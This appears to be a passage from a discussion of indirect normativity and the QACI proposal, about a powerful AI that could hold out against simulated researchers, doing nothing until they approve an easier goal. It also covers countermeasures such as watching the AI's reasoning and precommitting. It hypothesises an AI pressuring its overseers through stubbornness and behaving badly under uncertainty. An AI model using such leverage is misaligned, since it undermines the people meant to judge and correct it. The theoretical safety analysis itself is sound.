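Suppose the researchers want a future worth 1 to them, but the AI could more easily build one worth 0.4 and wants them to give that future the highest score. They simulate the AI and find that it will do nothing unless they agree. Agreeing gets them 0.4 and refusing gets them 0, so they agree. If the AI can predict this, it has a reason to be stubborn. It gains nothing from being stubborn if they would refuse anyway or would never look at what it does.

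The critic who raised this danger in 2012 at first thought it was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. The critic seems to have accepted the remedy, which is to give the program no input and have its researchers treat the outer AI like any other unsafe AI.

Christiano wanted the researchers to let the AI in once they are powerful enough, because that is how they control it. He added that they can watch the AI reasoning about them before they decide how much to reward it. If it plans to hold out for an easy goal, they can see the plan and reward the AI less.

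Another participant compared the arrangement to a trade. The AI can change our world but cares only about a number in the sealed computation, and the researchers can affect our world only by setting that number. In earlier discussions of such trades, people had expected humanity to get at best a small share of a world controlled by an unfriendly AI. This participant thought that carefully choosing the AI's goal and decision procedure might get humanity almost all of it.

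It is probably safest for the researchers to decide what they value and how they will respond to pressure before they study the AI. In QACI, they could record these decisions in the notes, but a later copy could still go against them.

Extra sessions don't delay the AI, which never has to run them, but they can make the researchers' conclusion harder for it to guess. Researchers who care about people outside might therefore also stop sooner or choose a more predictable answer, especially if they expect the AI to behave badly when it is uncertain. Cindy can reduce this pressure before the AI starts by writing that any answer she gives will put heavy weight on avoiding irreversible harm. The AI can read this on its first day and rely on it to the extent that it expects later copies of her to keep the promise.
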